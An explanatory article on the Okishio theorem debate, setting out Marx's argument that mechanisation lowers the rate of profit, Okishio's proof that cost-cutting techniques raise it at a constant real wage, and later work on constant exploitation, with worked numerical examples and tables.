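# Can profit rates fall when machines replace workers? The Okishio theorem debate

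## Marx's claim that mechanisation lowers the rate of profit

The Okishio theorem debate is a dispute among economists over whether replacing workers with machines can lower the rate of profit across a whole economy. The rate of profit is the profit of a period divided by the capital advanced to earn it, so a firm that advances £500 and makes £100 profit in a year earns 20 per cent. Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of capitalism, argued that competition pushes every firm to mechanise and that this lowers the rate for all of them. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio disputed this in 1961, when he published a proof that a cost-cutting technique cannot lower the general rate of profit if the real wage (the goods that an hour's pay buys) stays the same. The general rate is the single rate that would hold in every industry once competition had equalised returns.

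Economists before Marx also believed that profit rates fall as economies grow. Adam Smith thought that as capital accumulates, its owners compete harder and drive down profits. David Ricardo replied that competition can only equalise profits between trades. He attributed the general fall to rising wages, because farming spreads to poorer land, which makes food more expensive and pushes wages up.

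Marx agreed with Ricardo that the rate of profit falls but reversed his explanation, arguing that it falls because labour becomes more productive, not less. The editorial note to *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* dates his first statement of the idea to early 1858, in the notebooks now called the *Grundrisse*. The full version is in chapters 13 to 15 of *Capital Volume Three*, which his collaborator Friedrich Engels assembled from drafts and published in 1894, eleven years after Marx's death.

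### Why only living labour adds value

Marx's argument rests on the labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity's value is the labour time needed to produce it under average conditions, including the labour that earlier went into its materials and equipment. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx used the theory to divide a firm's capital into constant capital (c), the money spent on machines, buildings and materials, and variable capital (v), the money spent on wages.

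The names "constant capital" and "variable capital" reflect what happens to each part in production. Suppose a machine costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days. It passes £1 of value a day into the product and can never pass on more than £1,000 in total, however useful it is. With wages, an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a day, at a price that depends on what the worker needs to live on. If six hours of work add enough value to cover that price, the employer need not stop the work there. A twelve-hour day adds value equal to twice the wage, and the value added in the second six hours is surplus value, s, which Marx regarded as the source of all profit.

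Marx would have agreed that a machine can yield far more than it cost, if "more" means more goods. But his claim concerns value, and a machine that doubles output per hour only spreads the same hours of labour over twice as many articles. His premise is therefore partly a rule of accounting, and his conclusion depends on it, because someone who thinks that machines create profit in their own right has no reason to expect profit to shrink as machines replace people.

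### The formula, and what happens when c grows

With these three quantities the rate of profit r is

r = s / (c + v)

and dividing the top and bottom by v gives the form that the debate uses:

r = (s/v) / (c/v + 1)

The numerator, s/v, is the rate of exploitation, or unpaid labour time divided by paid labour time. Marx called c/v the organic composition of capital. In *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, a chapter of the first volume, he defined it as the ratio of the two outlays in so far as it is determined by technique. He therefore excluded changes caused only by prices, such as when a bad cotton harvest raises a spinning mill's spending on materials. He had in mind a firm that first spends half its capital on equipment and materials, then 80 per cent after adopting better methods.

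Chapter 13 of *Capital Volume Three* opens with a series of examples in which c grows while v and s both stay at 100. The first three columns below give Marx's figures, and the last adds the rate of exploitation that would have kept the rate of profit at its initial level.

| c | v | Rate of profit with s/v at 100% | s/v needed to hold the rate at 66⅔% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 66⅔% | 100% |
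| 100 | 100 | 50% | 133⅓% |
| 200 | 100 | 33⅓% | 200% |
| 300 | 100 | 25% | 266⅔% |
| 400 | 100 | 20% | 333⅓% |

Total profit can grow even as the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, constant capital rises from 4 million to 15 million and wages from 2 million to 3 million, while the rate of exploitation stays at 100 per cent. Profit rises from 2 million to 3 million, but the rate of profit falls from 33⅓ to 16⅔ per cent.

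The problem is in the last column of the table. Mechanisation makes the goods that workers live on cheaper, so it tends to raise s/v by itself, and nothing in the formula requires s/v to rise more slowly than c/v + 1. Marx knew this, and he answered in chapter 15 that higher exploitation can slow the fall but cannot prevent it, because a day has only so many hours. Even if they needed no wages, two workers labouring 12 hours each could supply at most 24 hours of unpaid work, while 24 workers who each give 2 unpaid hours supply 48.

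A workforce can never produce more surplus value than the total value it adds, v + s, so the rate of profit must stay below (v + s)/c. If c keeps growing relative to living labour, this limit falls towards zero, and the actual rate must eventually fall too. This is a better argument than the table, but it proves less than Marx wanted, because the rate can rise for a long time while the limit falls. If c is 100 and v and s are 50 each, the limit is 100 per cent and the rate is 33 per cent. If c then grows to 150 while cheaper food and clothing cut v to 20 and raise s to 80, the limit falls to 67 per cent but the rate rises to 47 per cent.

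### From the first adopter to the whole industry

The arithmetic so far deals with totals, which no single firm chooses, so Marx also needed to explain why firms would adopt methods that eventually lower their profits. His explanation has two steps, and *Capital Volume One* illustrates it with a numerical example.

In Marx's example, a worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each sells for a shilling (12 pence), of which sixpence replaces materials and equipment and sixpence is new value. The day's wage is 5 shillings. One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Each now contains only ninepence of value, but the rest of the trade still uses the old method, so the market price is still a shilling. The innovator charges tenpence, undersells everyone and makes three times the old surplus. The extra surplus disappears once rivals have copied the method and the price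 has fallen to ninepence. Marx was discussing surplus value here and did not calculate rates of profit, but they can be calculated from his figures if the capital advanced is taken to be one day's outlay.

| Situation | Price | Day's sales | Day's outlay | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 12d | 12s | 11s | 1s | 9.1% |
| One firm uses the new method | 10d | 20s | 17s | 3s | 17.6% |
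| Every firm uses the new method | 9d | 18s | 17s | 1s | 5.9% |
| A straggler keeps the old method | 9d | 9s | 11s | −2s | −18.2% |

Each firm's choice makes sense for that firm. The first to adopt the new method nearly doubles its rate of profit, and the others copy it because they would otherwise earn the rate in the bottom row of the table. Once they have all switched, every firm earns 5.9 per cent, down from 9.1 per cent at the start, and no single firm can restore the earlier rate by returning to the old method.

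"No capitalist ever voluntarily introduces a new method of production", Marx wrote in chapter 15, "so long as it reduces the rate of profit". Both sides of the later debate have to deal with this statement. In his account, the rate of profit falls afterwards, when competition has made the method general, and the fall is "wholly independent of the will of the capitalist".

The same chapter contains an example, reworked by Engels from Marx's notes, of a machine that nobody adopts. An article costs its maker 20 shillings, with 18 going to materials and wear and 2 to wages. Workers add a further 2 shillings of surplus value. A new machine halves the labour in each article, from 4 shillings' worth to 2, but adds 1 shilling of wear. Society would save a shilling's worth of labour on each article, but the capitalist would save nothing because he pays for only half of the labour. His wage bill would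 fall by a shilling and his wear would rise by a shilling, leaving his cost at 20. He therefore doesn't adopt the machine, especially since buying it would turn his present equipment into scrap. Firms thus judge a method by what they pay for, at the prices and wages in force when they consider it. Economists now call a technique viable if it lowers unit cost at those prices and wages, and Okishio's theorem uses the same test.

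Marx and Okishio agree about why a firm adopts a machine, but they disagree about the second step, how far the price falls once other firms copy it. In the table, the rate of profit falls to 5.9 per cent only if the price drops all the way to ninepence, the article's value in labour time. At about 9.3 pence, each copier would already be earning the old 9.1 per cent. Owners of capital in other trades, who also earn 9.1 per cent, would then have no motive to move in and force the price lower.

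Marx answers that, across the economy as a whole, total profit cannot exceed total surplus value. Each worker in this trade still produces one shilling of surplus value a day, while the capital behind that worker has grown from 11 shillings to 17. If the trade earns more than 5.9 per cent, it does so at the expense of other trades, and the average rate still falls. This argument is hard to reject if one accepts labour time as the measure of total profit, but without that premise the example gives no reason for the general rate to fall.

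### Cheaper machines and the other counteracting influences

Marx called his law a tendency because he thought other forces kept interrupting it. In chapter 14 he wrote that, given how much machinery the previous thirty years had brought, the puzzle was why the rate of profit had not fallen faster. He listed six influences that slow the fall. Employers lengthen or intensify the working day. They push wages below the value of labour-power, the cost of what workers normally need to live. Machines and materials get cheaper. Displaced workers provide cheap labour for new, labour-intensive industries. Foreign trade lowers the price of food and raw materials. Finally, shareholders in railways and similar ventures accept modest dividends, so these very capital-heavy businesses do not lower the average rate that other firms earn.

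Most of these delay the fall or depend on circumstances. Cheaper machines are a more serious problem for the argument, because they come from the same process that is supposed to lower the rate. Marx gives the example of a cotton spinner in a modern factory, who works up far more cotton than a spinner at a wheel did, though the value of that cotton has grown much less than its quantity. If each worker handles four times as many machines and each machine takes a quarter as much labour to make, c is unchanged. In chapter 13 Marx conceded that the rate of profit could rise if exploitation increased while equipment became substantially cheaper, but he held that "in reality" it will fall in the long run. He may be right, but he did not prove that the value of equipment per worker must rise despite this cheapening, and the ceiling argument needs that proof. The formula alone cannot show whether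 it does rise, though statisticians can look for the answer in measured profit rates.

### A constant real wage and a constant rate of exploitation

The phrase "constant wages" causes much confusion in the debate because it can mean two different things, which Marx distinguished in chapter 17 of *Capital Volume One*. In his example, a working day creates six shillings of value, three for the worker and three for the employer. Productivity then doubles, so everything takes half as much labour to produce.

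If the worker and the employer still get three shillings each from the day's value, the rate of exploitation stays at 100 per cent and the worker takes home twice as many goods. If the real wage stays constant instead, the worker takes home the same goods as before, which now cost one shilling and sixpence. The employer keeps four shillings and sixpence, and the rate of exploitation rises to 300 per cent.

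Whether the rate of exploitation or the real wage stays constant can determine whether the rate of profit rises or falls. Suppose constant capital in this example was six shillings a day, so that the rate of profit was 33 per cent, and mechanisation raises constant capital to ten shillings. The rate of profit falls to 23 per cent if the rate of exploitation stays constant, but rises to 39 per cent if the real wage does.

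Marx thought it a real possibility that the wage would settle somewhere in between. If it settled at two shillings and sixpence, the worker would have two-thirds more goods than before and exploitation would still have risen, to 140 per cent, but the rate of profit would be 28 per cent, lower than at the start. Marx called it absurd to explain falling profits by rising wages, except in unusual cases, but he meant wages as a share of the value that workers create. Measured in goods, the wage here has risen a great deal, and if it had not, the rate of profit would have risen.

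## Okishio's proof that cost-cutting techniques raise the rate of profit

Okishio's theorem assumes a constant real wage, not a constant rate of exploitation. Under that assumption, Okishio (1961) concluded in *Technical changes and the rate of profit* that the general rate of profit rises when firms choose cheaper methods, and that only a large enough rise in real wages can lower it.

The idea is older than Okishio's paper. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranowsky described it in 1901 using an economy with a single product, where it is easiest to follow. Suppose workers grow 100 tonnes of grain and receive 50 of them as wages, leaving employers a profit of 50 on a capital of 50. The employers then replace half the workers with machinery that costs as much grain as the wages it saves. If the harvest stays at 100 tonnes, capital and profit both remain 50 and the rate of profit remains 100 per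 cent, even though the organic composition of capital has risen. Employers have reason to make the change only if it gives them more grain, and in that case the rate of profit rises.

In 1934 the Kyoto economist Kei Shibata, in *On the Law of Decline in the Rate of Profit*, accepted this argument for one product but thought that Tugan-Baranowsky had failed to extend it to several. Shibata's examples have separate industries for consumption goods, means of production and money. Capital starts with four parts constant to one part variable and earns 20 per cent. Shibata then raised this ratio, the organic composition of capital, to 4.03 in two ways. In the first, the rate of profit falls to 19.88 per cent, as Marx expected, but the goods also become more expensive, so no firm trying to cut its costs would have adopted the method. In the second, costs fall and the rate of profit rises to 20.08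 per cent. The organic composition is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the rate of profit rises or falls.

The American economist Paul Samuelson made a similar point in 1957. *The transformation from value determination to value realization* (Wang, Li and Gu, 2021) summarises it as the claim that technical progress, a constant real wage and a falling rate of profit cannot all occur together if capitalists act rationally. Okishio gave a general proof, which caused a stir among Marxists partly because he was a Marxist economist himself.

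### The theorem and its premises

Suppose every industry earns the same rate of profit and one firm finds a viable (cost-cutting) technique. Suppose also that the whole industry adopts the technique, the real wage stays the same, and competition equalises returns again. The new general rate of profit is then higher than the old one if the industry is basic, meaning that its product enters, directly or indirectly, into the production of every good, counting the goods that workers consume as inputs.

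The proof needs these premises:

- Each industry makes a single product, so no process yields both wool and mutton.
- All capital is circulating capital, which firms use up within one production period, and the period is the same length everywhere.
- Labour is of one kind and is the only input that industry does not produce for itself. Land and other scarce natural resources play no part.
- Every industry earns the same rate of profit before the change, and again after it.
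- An hour's pay buys the same bundle of goods before and after, and workers spend all of it.
- Firms adopt a technique only if it is viable.
- The change happens in a basic industry.

Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, attributes the first three to Okishio as simplifying assumptions. If land were scarce, for example, landlords could collect rent, as in Ricardo's theory, and a method that needed more farmland might raise rents by more than it saved. The first premise matters too, because the economist Neri Salvadori later found a counterexample in which a single process makes more than one product. Other economists have extended the theorem to durable equipment, with some restrictions.

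Hardly anyone defends the constant real wage as a description of history, and Roemer (1978) remarks in *Continuing Controversy on the Falling Rate of Profit* that no one believes it. The assumption is there to separate the effect of mechanisation on the rate of profit from the effect of wages. If the rate can fall even when wages buy no more than before, mechanisation is responsible, as Marx thought. If it cannot, the explanation for any fall must include wages or the failure of another premise.

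### An economy with two industries

Let A be the table of material inputs that a unit of each good requires, l the hours of labour it requires, p the list of prices, w the hourly wage and b the bundle of goods that an hour's pay buys. Prices then satisfy

p = (1 + r)(pA + wl), with w = pb

The price of each good is its cost plus profit on that cost at the general rate, r, and the hourly wage is exactly enough to buy the bundle.

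Suppose there are only two industries, one making machines and the other making a wage good. It takes half a machine and one hour of labour to make a machine, and a quarter of a machine and one hour to make a unit of the wage good. An hour's pay is 0.4 of a unit of the wage good, whose price is 1. If p now stands for the price of a machine, the equations are

machines: p = (1 + r)(0.5p + 0.4)

wage good: 1 = (1 + r)(0.25p + 0.4)

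Solving the two equations for their two unknowns gives a general rate of profit of 29.8 per cent and a machine price of 1.481. A machine costs 1.140 to make.

A firm now finds a way to make a machine with 0.6 of a machine and half an hour of labour. This technique is mechanisation in Marx's sense, since it uses more equipment and less labour. At current prices the unit cost falls to 1.088, so the technique is viable.

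| Situation | Price of a machine | Cost of making it | Machine maker's rate of profit | Wage-good makers' rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 1.481 | 1.140 | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| One firm uses the new method | 1.481 | 1.088 | 36.0% | 29.8% |
| Every machine maker uses the new method | 1.380 | 1.028 | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| A straggler keeps the old method | 1.380 | 1.090 | 26.6% | 34.2% |

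As in Marx's account, the first adopter's gain shrinks and a firm that lags behind loses. But the final rate of profit here is 4.4 percentage points above the initial rate, whereas in Marx's example of the twelve-hour day it was below the initial rate.

The difference comes from how far the price falls. The price of a machine would have to drop to 1.175 to push machine makers back to a 29.8 per cent rate of profit. At that price, wage-good makers, who buy machines, would earn 44.1 per cent, so owners of capital would start moving from machine-making to the wage-good industry long before the price fell that far. Capital stops moving at a price of 1.380, where both industries earn 34.2 per cent. Part of the adopter's gain passes to its customers through cheaper machines, which raises their rate of profit.

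### The cost criterion and the productivity criterion

Okishio distinguished two tests for a new technique. Under the productivity criterion, it must reduce the total labour a product requires, including the labour in its materials and machines. Under the cost criterion, it must reduce what the firm pays. Okishio argued that capitalists use the cost criterion, and that Marx's conclusion failed partly because he neglected this.

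The two tests can give different results. The table below compares four ways of making a machine, with the wage fixed at 0.4 of the wage good. Each method's labour figure is for an industry that uses only that method.

| Inputs for one machine | Total labour required | Unit cost at the original prices | General rate of profit if every machine maker used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 machine, 1 hour (the original) | 2.00 hours | 1.140 | 29.8% |
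| 0.6 machine, 0.5 hour | 1.25 hours | 1.088 | 34.2% |
| 0.6 machine, 0.7 hour | 1.75 hours | 1.168 | 27.7% |
| 0.4 machine, 1.3 hours | 2.17 hours | 1.112 | 31.5% |

Marx's argument requires the third method. It saves labour, uses more equipment and would lower the general rate of profit if everyone adopted it. Yet no firm will be the first to adopt it, because it costs more than the original method. The fourth is wasteful from society's point of view, since it increases the labour in each machine, but firms will adopt it and the rate of profit will rise.

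The tests disagree because a firm's costs do not accurately reflect labour time. A machine contains 2 hours of labour, but at the original prices it costs as much as 3.7 hours' pay, partly because employers pay for only some of the labour in it and partly because its price includes profit at every earlier stage. Equipment therefore looks expensive compared with workers, so firms do not adopt some machines that would save labour.

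As a criticism of Marx, this is unfair in one respect, because his example of the machine that nobody adopts already makes the same point. Duménil and Lévy, in *Testing for the Marxian-Classical Criterion of Technical Choice*, object to the phrase "Okishio's criterion" because the idea is already in Smith, Ricardo and Marx. Lopez (2022), in *Contribución a la crítica de Nobuo Okishio*, a hostile commentary, likewise replies that Marx's capitalists consider both cost and productivity. But neither objection affects the theorem. Marx had the right test for the first adopter but did not follow its consequences through the prices that every other industry pays.

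The theorem's test also assumes that capitalists compare methods at current prices. In his dictionary entry *Choice of Technique and the Rate of Profit* (2018), however, Okishio wrote that capitalists maximise the rate of profit they expect, so they need to forecast prices and wages.

### Why the general rate must rise

A short version of the proof needs almost no mathematics. Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997), in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*, use its main step, which is to measure every price in hours of pay and suppose that the general rate of profit did not rise. Machine makers then have lower costs and no higher percentage markup for profit, so machines become cheaper in hours of pay. Anything made with machines becomes cheaper too, including the wage good. An hour's pay therefore buys more of the wage good, which means the real wage has risen. The theorem assumes that the real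 wage has not risen, so the rate of profit must have.

In the two-industry example, if the rate of profit stayed at 29.8 per cent and the hourly money wage stayed at 0.4, the price of the wage good would fall from 1 to 0.901. An hour's pay would then buy 0.444 of a unit, 11 per cent more than before. The gain from the new technique can go to wages or to profit, and all of it goes to profit if the real wage is fixed. If the real wage rose above 0.444, the rate of profit would fall below 29.8 per cent despite the better technique, which is the exception Okishio allowed.

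The full proof covers any number of industries, and Bowles gives a compact version. Since w = pb, the wage can be replaced by the goods that workers buy with it, and the price equations become

p = (1 + r)pM, where M = A + bl

The table M lists everything used up in making a unit of each good, including what the workers consume. Making one machine, for instance, originally uses up 0.5 of a machine and 0.4 of a unit of the wage good. The equations then mean that every good's inputs cost the same fraction of its price. This fraction, called the dominant eigenvalue of M, is 0.770 in the example. Dividing 1 by it gives 1.298, or a rate of profit of 29.8 per cent.

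The proof relies on a theorem by Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius about tables with no negative numbers. If every good enters directly or indirectly into every other, only one value of the fraction is compatible with positive prices. If any number in the table falls and none increases, the fraction also falls, so the rate of profit rises.

This settles the question for a technique that uses less of one input and no more of any other. Mechanisation is harder to assess because it uses less labour but more equipment, so one number in the table falls and another rises. Bowles therefore introduces a third technique, the new one with just enough waste added to make it cost the same as the old one.

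| Used up in making one machine | Old technique | New technique with added waste | New technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.6 |
| Wage good, consumed by workers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first case, machine makers switch from the old technique to the wasteful one. A machine still costs 1.140 at the original prices, so they can go on selling at 1.481 and earning 29.8 per cent. The wage-good industry is unaffected. The original prices and rate of profit therefore still solve the equations, and by the first part of the Perron–Frobenius theorem there is no other solution. The general rate of profit stays the same even though the mix of inputs has changed a great deal.

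The second step is to remove the waste, which lowers machine use from 0.635 to 0.6 and changes nothing else in the table. By the second part of the theorem, the fraction must therefore fall. It drops from 0.770 to 0.745, which gives a rate of profit of 34.2 per cent. The same two steps work for any viable technique, because a technique that costs less than the old one always leaves room to add some waste.

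Bowles also shows that firms won't want to return to the old technique once prices have adjusted, as the straggler's 26.6 per cent illustrates. If the old technique were cheaper at the new prices, then by the same argument returning to it would raise the rate of profit, which contradicts the proof that switching to the new technique raised it.

Critics of the theorem generally accept this mathematics. In *The Okishio Theorem: An Obituary*, Andrew Kliman grants that the Perron–Frobenius theorem is true but disputes the economic conclusions others draw from it.

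### Exploitation and the organic composition of capital

The new technique in the example also raises Marx's rate of exploitation, the ratio of unpaid to paid labour. Under the original technique, a machine contains 2 hours of labour and a unit of the wage good contains 1.5. Workers earn 0.4 units of the wage good per hour, which contain 0.6 hours of labour. The other 0.4 hours are unpaid, so the rate of exploitation is 67 per cent. Under the new technique, a machine contains 1.25 hours of labour and a unit of the wage good contains 1.31. The same pay now contains only 0.525 hours of labour, so the rate of exploitation rises to 90 per cent.

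| Measured in labour time | Machine industry, before | Machine industry, after | Wage-good industry, before | Wage-good industry, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic composition, c/v | 1.67 | 2.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Rate of profit, s/(c + v) | 25.0% | 23.5% | 36.4% | 56.7% |

The organic composition rises in the industry that mechanises, as Marx said, and the rate of profit there, measured in labour time, falls. But the wage-good industry uses the same number of machines as before, and each now contains much less labour, so its organic composition falls. Roemer proves that a viable technique that replaces labour with equipment always raises the organic composition of the industry that adopts it, but may raise or lower that of any other industry and of the whole economy.

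Roemer also explains why the price rate of profit, which capitalists actually earn, does not fall when the machine industry's rate measured in labour time does. The price rate is always an average of the industries' labour-time rates, and here 34.2 per cent lies between 23.5 and 56.7. These rates can fall in some industries, but they cannot all fall far enough to bring the average below its old level.

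Nothing in Marx's formula required the rate of exploitation to rise more slowly than c/v + 1. Roemer argues that with a constant real wage and viable techniques, exploitation always rises enough to offset the higher organic composition. He therefore thought that Marxists and their opponents were wasting their time by arguing over how fast the organic composition had risen in the twentieth century. In his view, opponents who replied that it had hardly risen conceded too much, because they implied that a faster rise could have lowered the rate of profit without any change in wages. His logic seems right, but measurements of the organic composition are still useful to anyone who doubts the theorem's premises.

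### The maximum rate of profit

In the example, mechanisation does lower the maximum rate of profit, which is the rate employers would earn if wages were zero. The original technique uses half a machine to produce one, so the maximum is 100 per cent. The new technique uses 0.6 of a machine, which lowers the maximum to 66.7 per cent, even though the actual rate rises from 29.8 to 34.2 per cent. When wages are zero, saving labour does not reduce costs, so only the extra equipment affects the rate.

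This limit is closely related to Marx's argument that the rate of profit must stay below (v + s)/c, the ratio of living labour to constant capital. The two limits are identical in the machine industry, whose only material input is its own product. Ben Fine and Laurence Harris, and separately Anwar Shaikh, saw the falling maximum as a partial defence of Marx. In a passage that Roemer quotes, Shaikh wrote that if the limit keeps falling, it would seem that "sooner or later the actual rate of profit must necessarily fall".

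Roemer answers that the maximum rate of profit can fall forever without reaching zero. Suppose firms adopt one viable technique after another, each using more equipment and less labour, while the real wage stays fixed. At every step the actual rate rises and the maximum falls, so the gap between them narrows. But the maximum can never be lower than the actual rate at the same date, so it can never drop below any actual rate the economy has already reached. In the example, once the general rate is 34.2 per cent, no later series of such techniques can bring the maximum below 34.2 per cent.

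Roemer adds that the actual and maximum rates of profit can't converge on the same limit as long as workers receive a positive wage. This is true only if the labour needed per unit of output does not shrink towards zero. If it does, the wage cost per unit also shrinks towards zero, whatever the hourly wage, and the actual rate can rise to the maximum.

Okishio tried to use the limit to defend Marx. According to Fujimoto in *Marx All Vindicated*, Okishio suggested that his theorem holds only for a short time, and that over the long run a rising organic composition drives the rate of profit down to zero. Fujimoto replied that one can construct an economy in which the rate of profit rises for several hundred years while the maximum rate falls continuously. Roemer makes a stronger objection. If the ratio of living labour to constant capital went to zero throughout the economy, the rate of profit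 would also have to go to zero, which the theorem rules out while real wages are fixed and firms adopt only viable techniques. Roemer also notes that Okishio offered no evidence that the ratio does go to zero.

Marx's ceiling argument requires the value of equipment per worker to rise without limit, which will not happen if firms choose techniques by cost at a fixed real wage.

### Luxury industries and new products

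Okishio's theorem does not establish a rise in the rate of profit when the new technique is introduced in a non-basic industry, such as one that makes luxuries for capitalists. His example, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, has three industries and measures prices in units of hourly pay.

| Industry | Means of production used | Labour used | Price at a general rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production | 1/2 | 10 | 60 |
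| Wage good | 1/4 | 15 | 45 |
| Luxury good | 1/5 | 16 | 42 |

Prices here are measured in hours of pay, and an hour's pay buys 1/45 of the wage good. If the wage-good makers switch to a method that uses a third of a unit of means of production and about 1.5 units of labour, their cost at the original prices falls from 30 to 21.5, and the general rate of profit rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The wage good still costs 45 afterwards because the real wage is fixed. The improvement instead raises the price of means of production from 60 to 80.

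Suppose instead that the luxury makers halve their labour from 16 units to 8. Their cost falls from 28 to 20, and the first to adopt the method earns 110 per cent while the price is still 42. Competition then lowers the price to 30, at which luxury makers earn 50 per cent like everyone else. The general rate doesn't change, because no firm uses the luxury as an input and no worker buys it, so its lower price reduces nobody's costs. Mathematically, the first two industries and the wage determine the general rate of profit, and the price of the luxury follows from it.

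Okishio credited this result to Ricardo, and Shibata credited a version of it to the economist Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who published it in 1907. It conflicts with Marx's method, in which the capital and surplus value of every industry go into the average rate of profit. Lopez defends Marx, insisting that an industry's organic composition matters, not whether workers consume its product. That follows if the labour time workers perform determines total profit. But capitalists compare returns in prices, and if luxury makers earned less than 50 per cent, some of them would leave the trade until the price recovered. The rate of profit in the rest of the economy would not have to fall.

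Nakatani and Hagiwara point out that a cost-cutting technique obviously raises the first adopter's profit at the old prices. But in a luxury industry it does not raise the general rate of profit at the new prices, so the luxury case also answers the common complaint that the theorem is trivial because cutting costs obviously raises profit.

Nakatani and Hagiwara also extended the theorem to new products, which Okishio's proof left out. A new kind of machine must earn its maker more than the general rate of profit and cut costs for its buyer. If it does both, the general rate rises, for much the same reason as when the buyer finds a better method. New consumer goods are harder to handle because workers who buy them no longer consume the old bundle, so Nakatani and Hagiwara replaced the constant real wage with the condition that workers are at least as well off as before. This holds if workers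 could still afford the old bundle but prefer the new one, and the general rate then rises in this case too. A product that begins as a luxury leaves the rate unchanged at first, but if it becomes cheap enough for workers to buy regularly, its industry becomes basic and further savings in making it raise the general rate.

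## The view that profit rates fall because wages rise with productivity

Okishio's theorem leaves one exception. If real wages rise enough, the general rate of profit falls even when firms adopt cheaper techniques. Several economists base their reading of Marx on this exception, arguing that he and Okishio can both be right because they held different things constant. Okishio fixed the real wage, while Marx, in his main examples, fixed the rate of exploitation, so real wages rise with productivity.

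Laibman (1982), in *Technical Change the Real Wage and the Rate of Exploitation*, found that rational firms in a two-industry economy can lower the general rate of profit if the rate of exploitation stays constant. Duncan Foley made a similar argument in *Understanding Capital* (1986). Michl, in *The Falling Rate of Profit as a Research Program*, calls this view the Standard Interpretation because leading textbooks on Marx's economics adopt it.

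Petith (2002), in *A Descriptive and Analytic Look at Marx's Own Explanations*, traces the basic observation to Natalie Moszkowska's writings of the late 1920s. Joan Robinson and Paul Sweezy concluded in 1942 that Marx had overlooked it and so contradicted his own assumption of a constant wage. Petith thinks that Marx saw it clearly, tried in his notebooks of 1862–63 to show that the rate of profit would fall even with a fixed wage, and knew that he had failed. If so, a rising wage can support Marx's conclusion, but he was looking for an argument that didn't depend on one.

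### Constant exploitation in the two-industry example

In the two-industry example, machine makers switched from a method that uses half a machine and one hour of labour to one that uses 0.6 of a machine and half an hour of labour. With the hourly wage fixed at 0.4 of a unit of the wage good, the general rate of profit rose from 29.8 to 34.2 per cent and the rate of exploitation from 67 to 90 per cent.

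The wage that would have kept exploitation at 67 per cent depends on the labour in each good. A machine contains the labour in the equipment used up in making it plus the labour of the people who make it. If λ is the labour in one machine, the new method gives λ = 0.6λ + 0.5, so λ is 1.25 hours. At a 67 per cent rate of exploitation, an hour's pay must buy goods that contain 0.6 hours of labour.

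| | Original technique | New technique |
|---|---|---|
| Labour in a machine | 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 hours | 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.25 hours |
| Labour in a unit of the wage good | 0.25 × 2 + 1 = 1.5 hours | 0.25 × 1.25 + 1 = 1.3125 hours |
| Hourly wage that contains 0.6 hours of labour | 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.400 | 0.6 ÷ 1.3125 = 0.457 |

The real wage has to rise by 14 per cent. Putting different wages into the price equations for the new technique gives these general rates of profit:

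| Hourly wage | Rise in the real wage | Rate of exploitation | General rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | none | 90% | 34.2% |
| 0.444 | 11% | 72% | 29.8% |
| 0.450 | 12.5% | 69% | 29.2% |
| 0.457 | 14% | 67% | 28.5% |

To keep exploitation constant, wages must rise by more than the 11 per cent that uses up the gain from the new technique, because the technique saves more labour than money. It replaces half an hour of labour with a tenth of a machine. The extra equipment offsets 40 per cent of the saving when measured by the labour initially needed to make it, but 74 per cent when measured in money, because machines cost more, relative to wages, than their labour content suggests.

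With exploitation constant, however, the rate of profit falls as Marx concluded only when the new technique cuts costs modestly. Suppose the new method needed only 0.55 of a machine, with the same half hour of labour. The wage would have to rise by 17 per cent to keep exploitation constant, yet the general rate of profit would increase to 32.4 per cent. This method also uses more equipment than the original, but it makes machines so much cheaper that every industry can afford the higher wage.

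### Basu and Orellana's three results

Basu and Orellana (2023), in *Technical change, constant rate of exploitation and falling rate of profit*, extended Laibman's argument to any number of industries using circulating capital. They also let the mix of goods that workers buy change, and proved three results:

1. After a viable technical change, the general rate of profit falls while exploitation stays constant if workers' new bundle of goods has three properties. It contains as much labour as the old bundle did before the change. It costs more than the old bundle at the original prices. And the extra pay adds more to the innovating industry's unit cost than the new technique saves.
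2. Infinitely many such bundles exist if one good is expensive enough for the labour it contains. Its original price in hours of pay, divided by its labour content after the change, must exceed (1 + e)(1 + k). Here e is the rate of exploitation, and k is the saving in unit cost divided by the new technique's labour cost at the old wage.
3. Whatever technology the economy starts with, some viable technique that saves labour and uses more materials will satisfy that inequality. The only requirement is that at least one good's original price in hours of pay is more than 1 + e times its original labour content.

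An earlier version (Basu and Orellana 2022, in *Marx after Okishio*) gives an example with three industries. One of them adopts a technique that cuts its labour by 28 per cent, uses slightly more of every material and lowers its unit cost by about 1 per cent. Workers at first consume equal amounts of the three goods, and afterwards almost only the second. Exploitation is unchanged, and the general rate of profit falls from 17.6 to 16.0 per cent. The fall doesn't depend on this change in consumption, which looks contrived. If workers instead received 6.7 per cent more of every good, exploitation would also stay constant and the rate of profit would fall to 16.5 per cent.

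Basu and Orellana prove that the rate of profit can fall, but they do not claim that workers will always win a wage bundle that makes it fall, or require that workers would want such a bundle. In the two-industry example, machines satisfy the inequality in the second result but the wage good does not, so a bundle with all three properties would have to pay workers partly in machines. The rate of profit still falls in that example with ordinary wages, because the three properties are sufficient for a fall but not necessary.

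Basu and Orellana add that exploitation can rise while the rate of profit falls, which matters because Marx expected exploitation to rise as capitalism developed. At the wage of 0.450 in the table above, for example, exploitation rises from the original 67 per cent to 69, while the rate of profit falls from 29.8 per cent to 29.2.

In *Changes in the real wage and the rate of profit* (1981), Roemer used a different wage rule, under which workers and capitalists keep their relative shares after an innovation. According to Basu and Orellana's summary, viable mechanisation then lowers the general rate of profit if it happens in the capital-goods industry and leaves it unchanged if it happens in the consumer-goods industry. But the shares can stay constant in both industries only if the industries pay different wages, which is hard to reconcile with competition for workers. Assuming a constant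 rate of exploitation avoids this problem.

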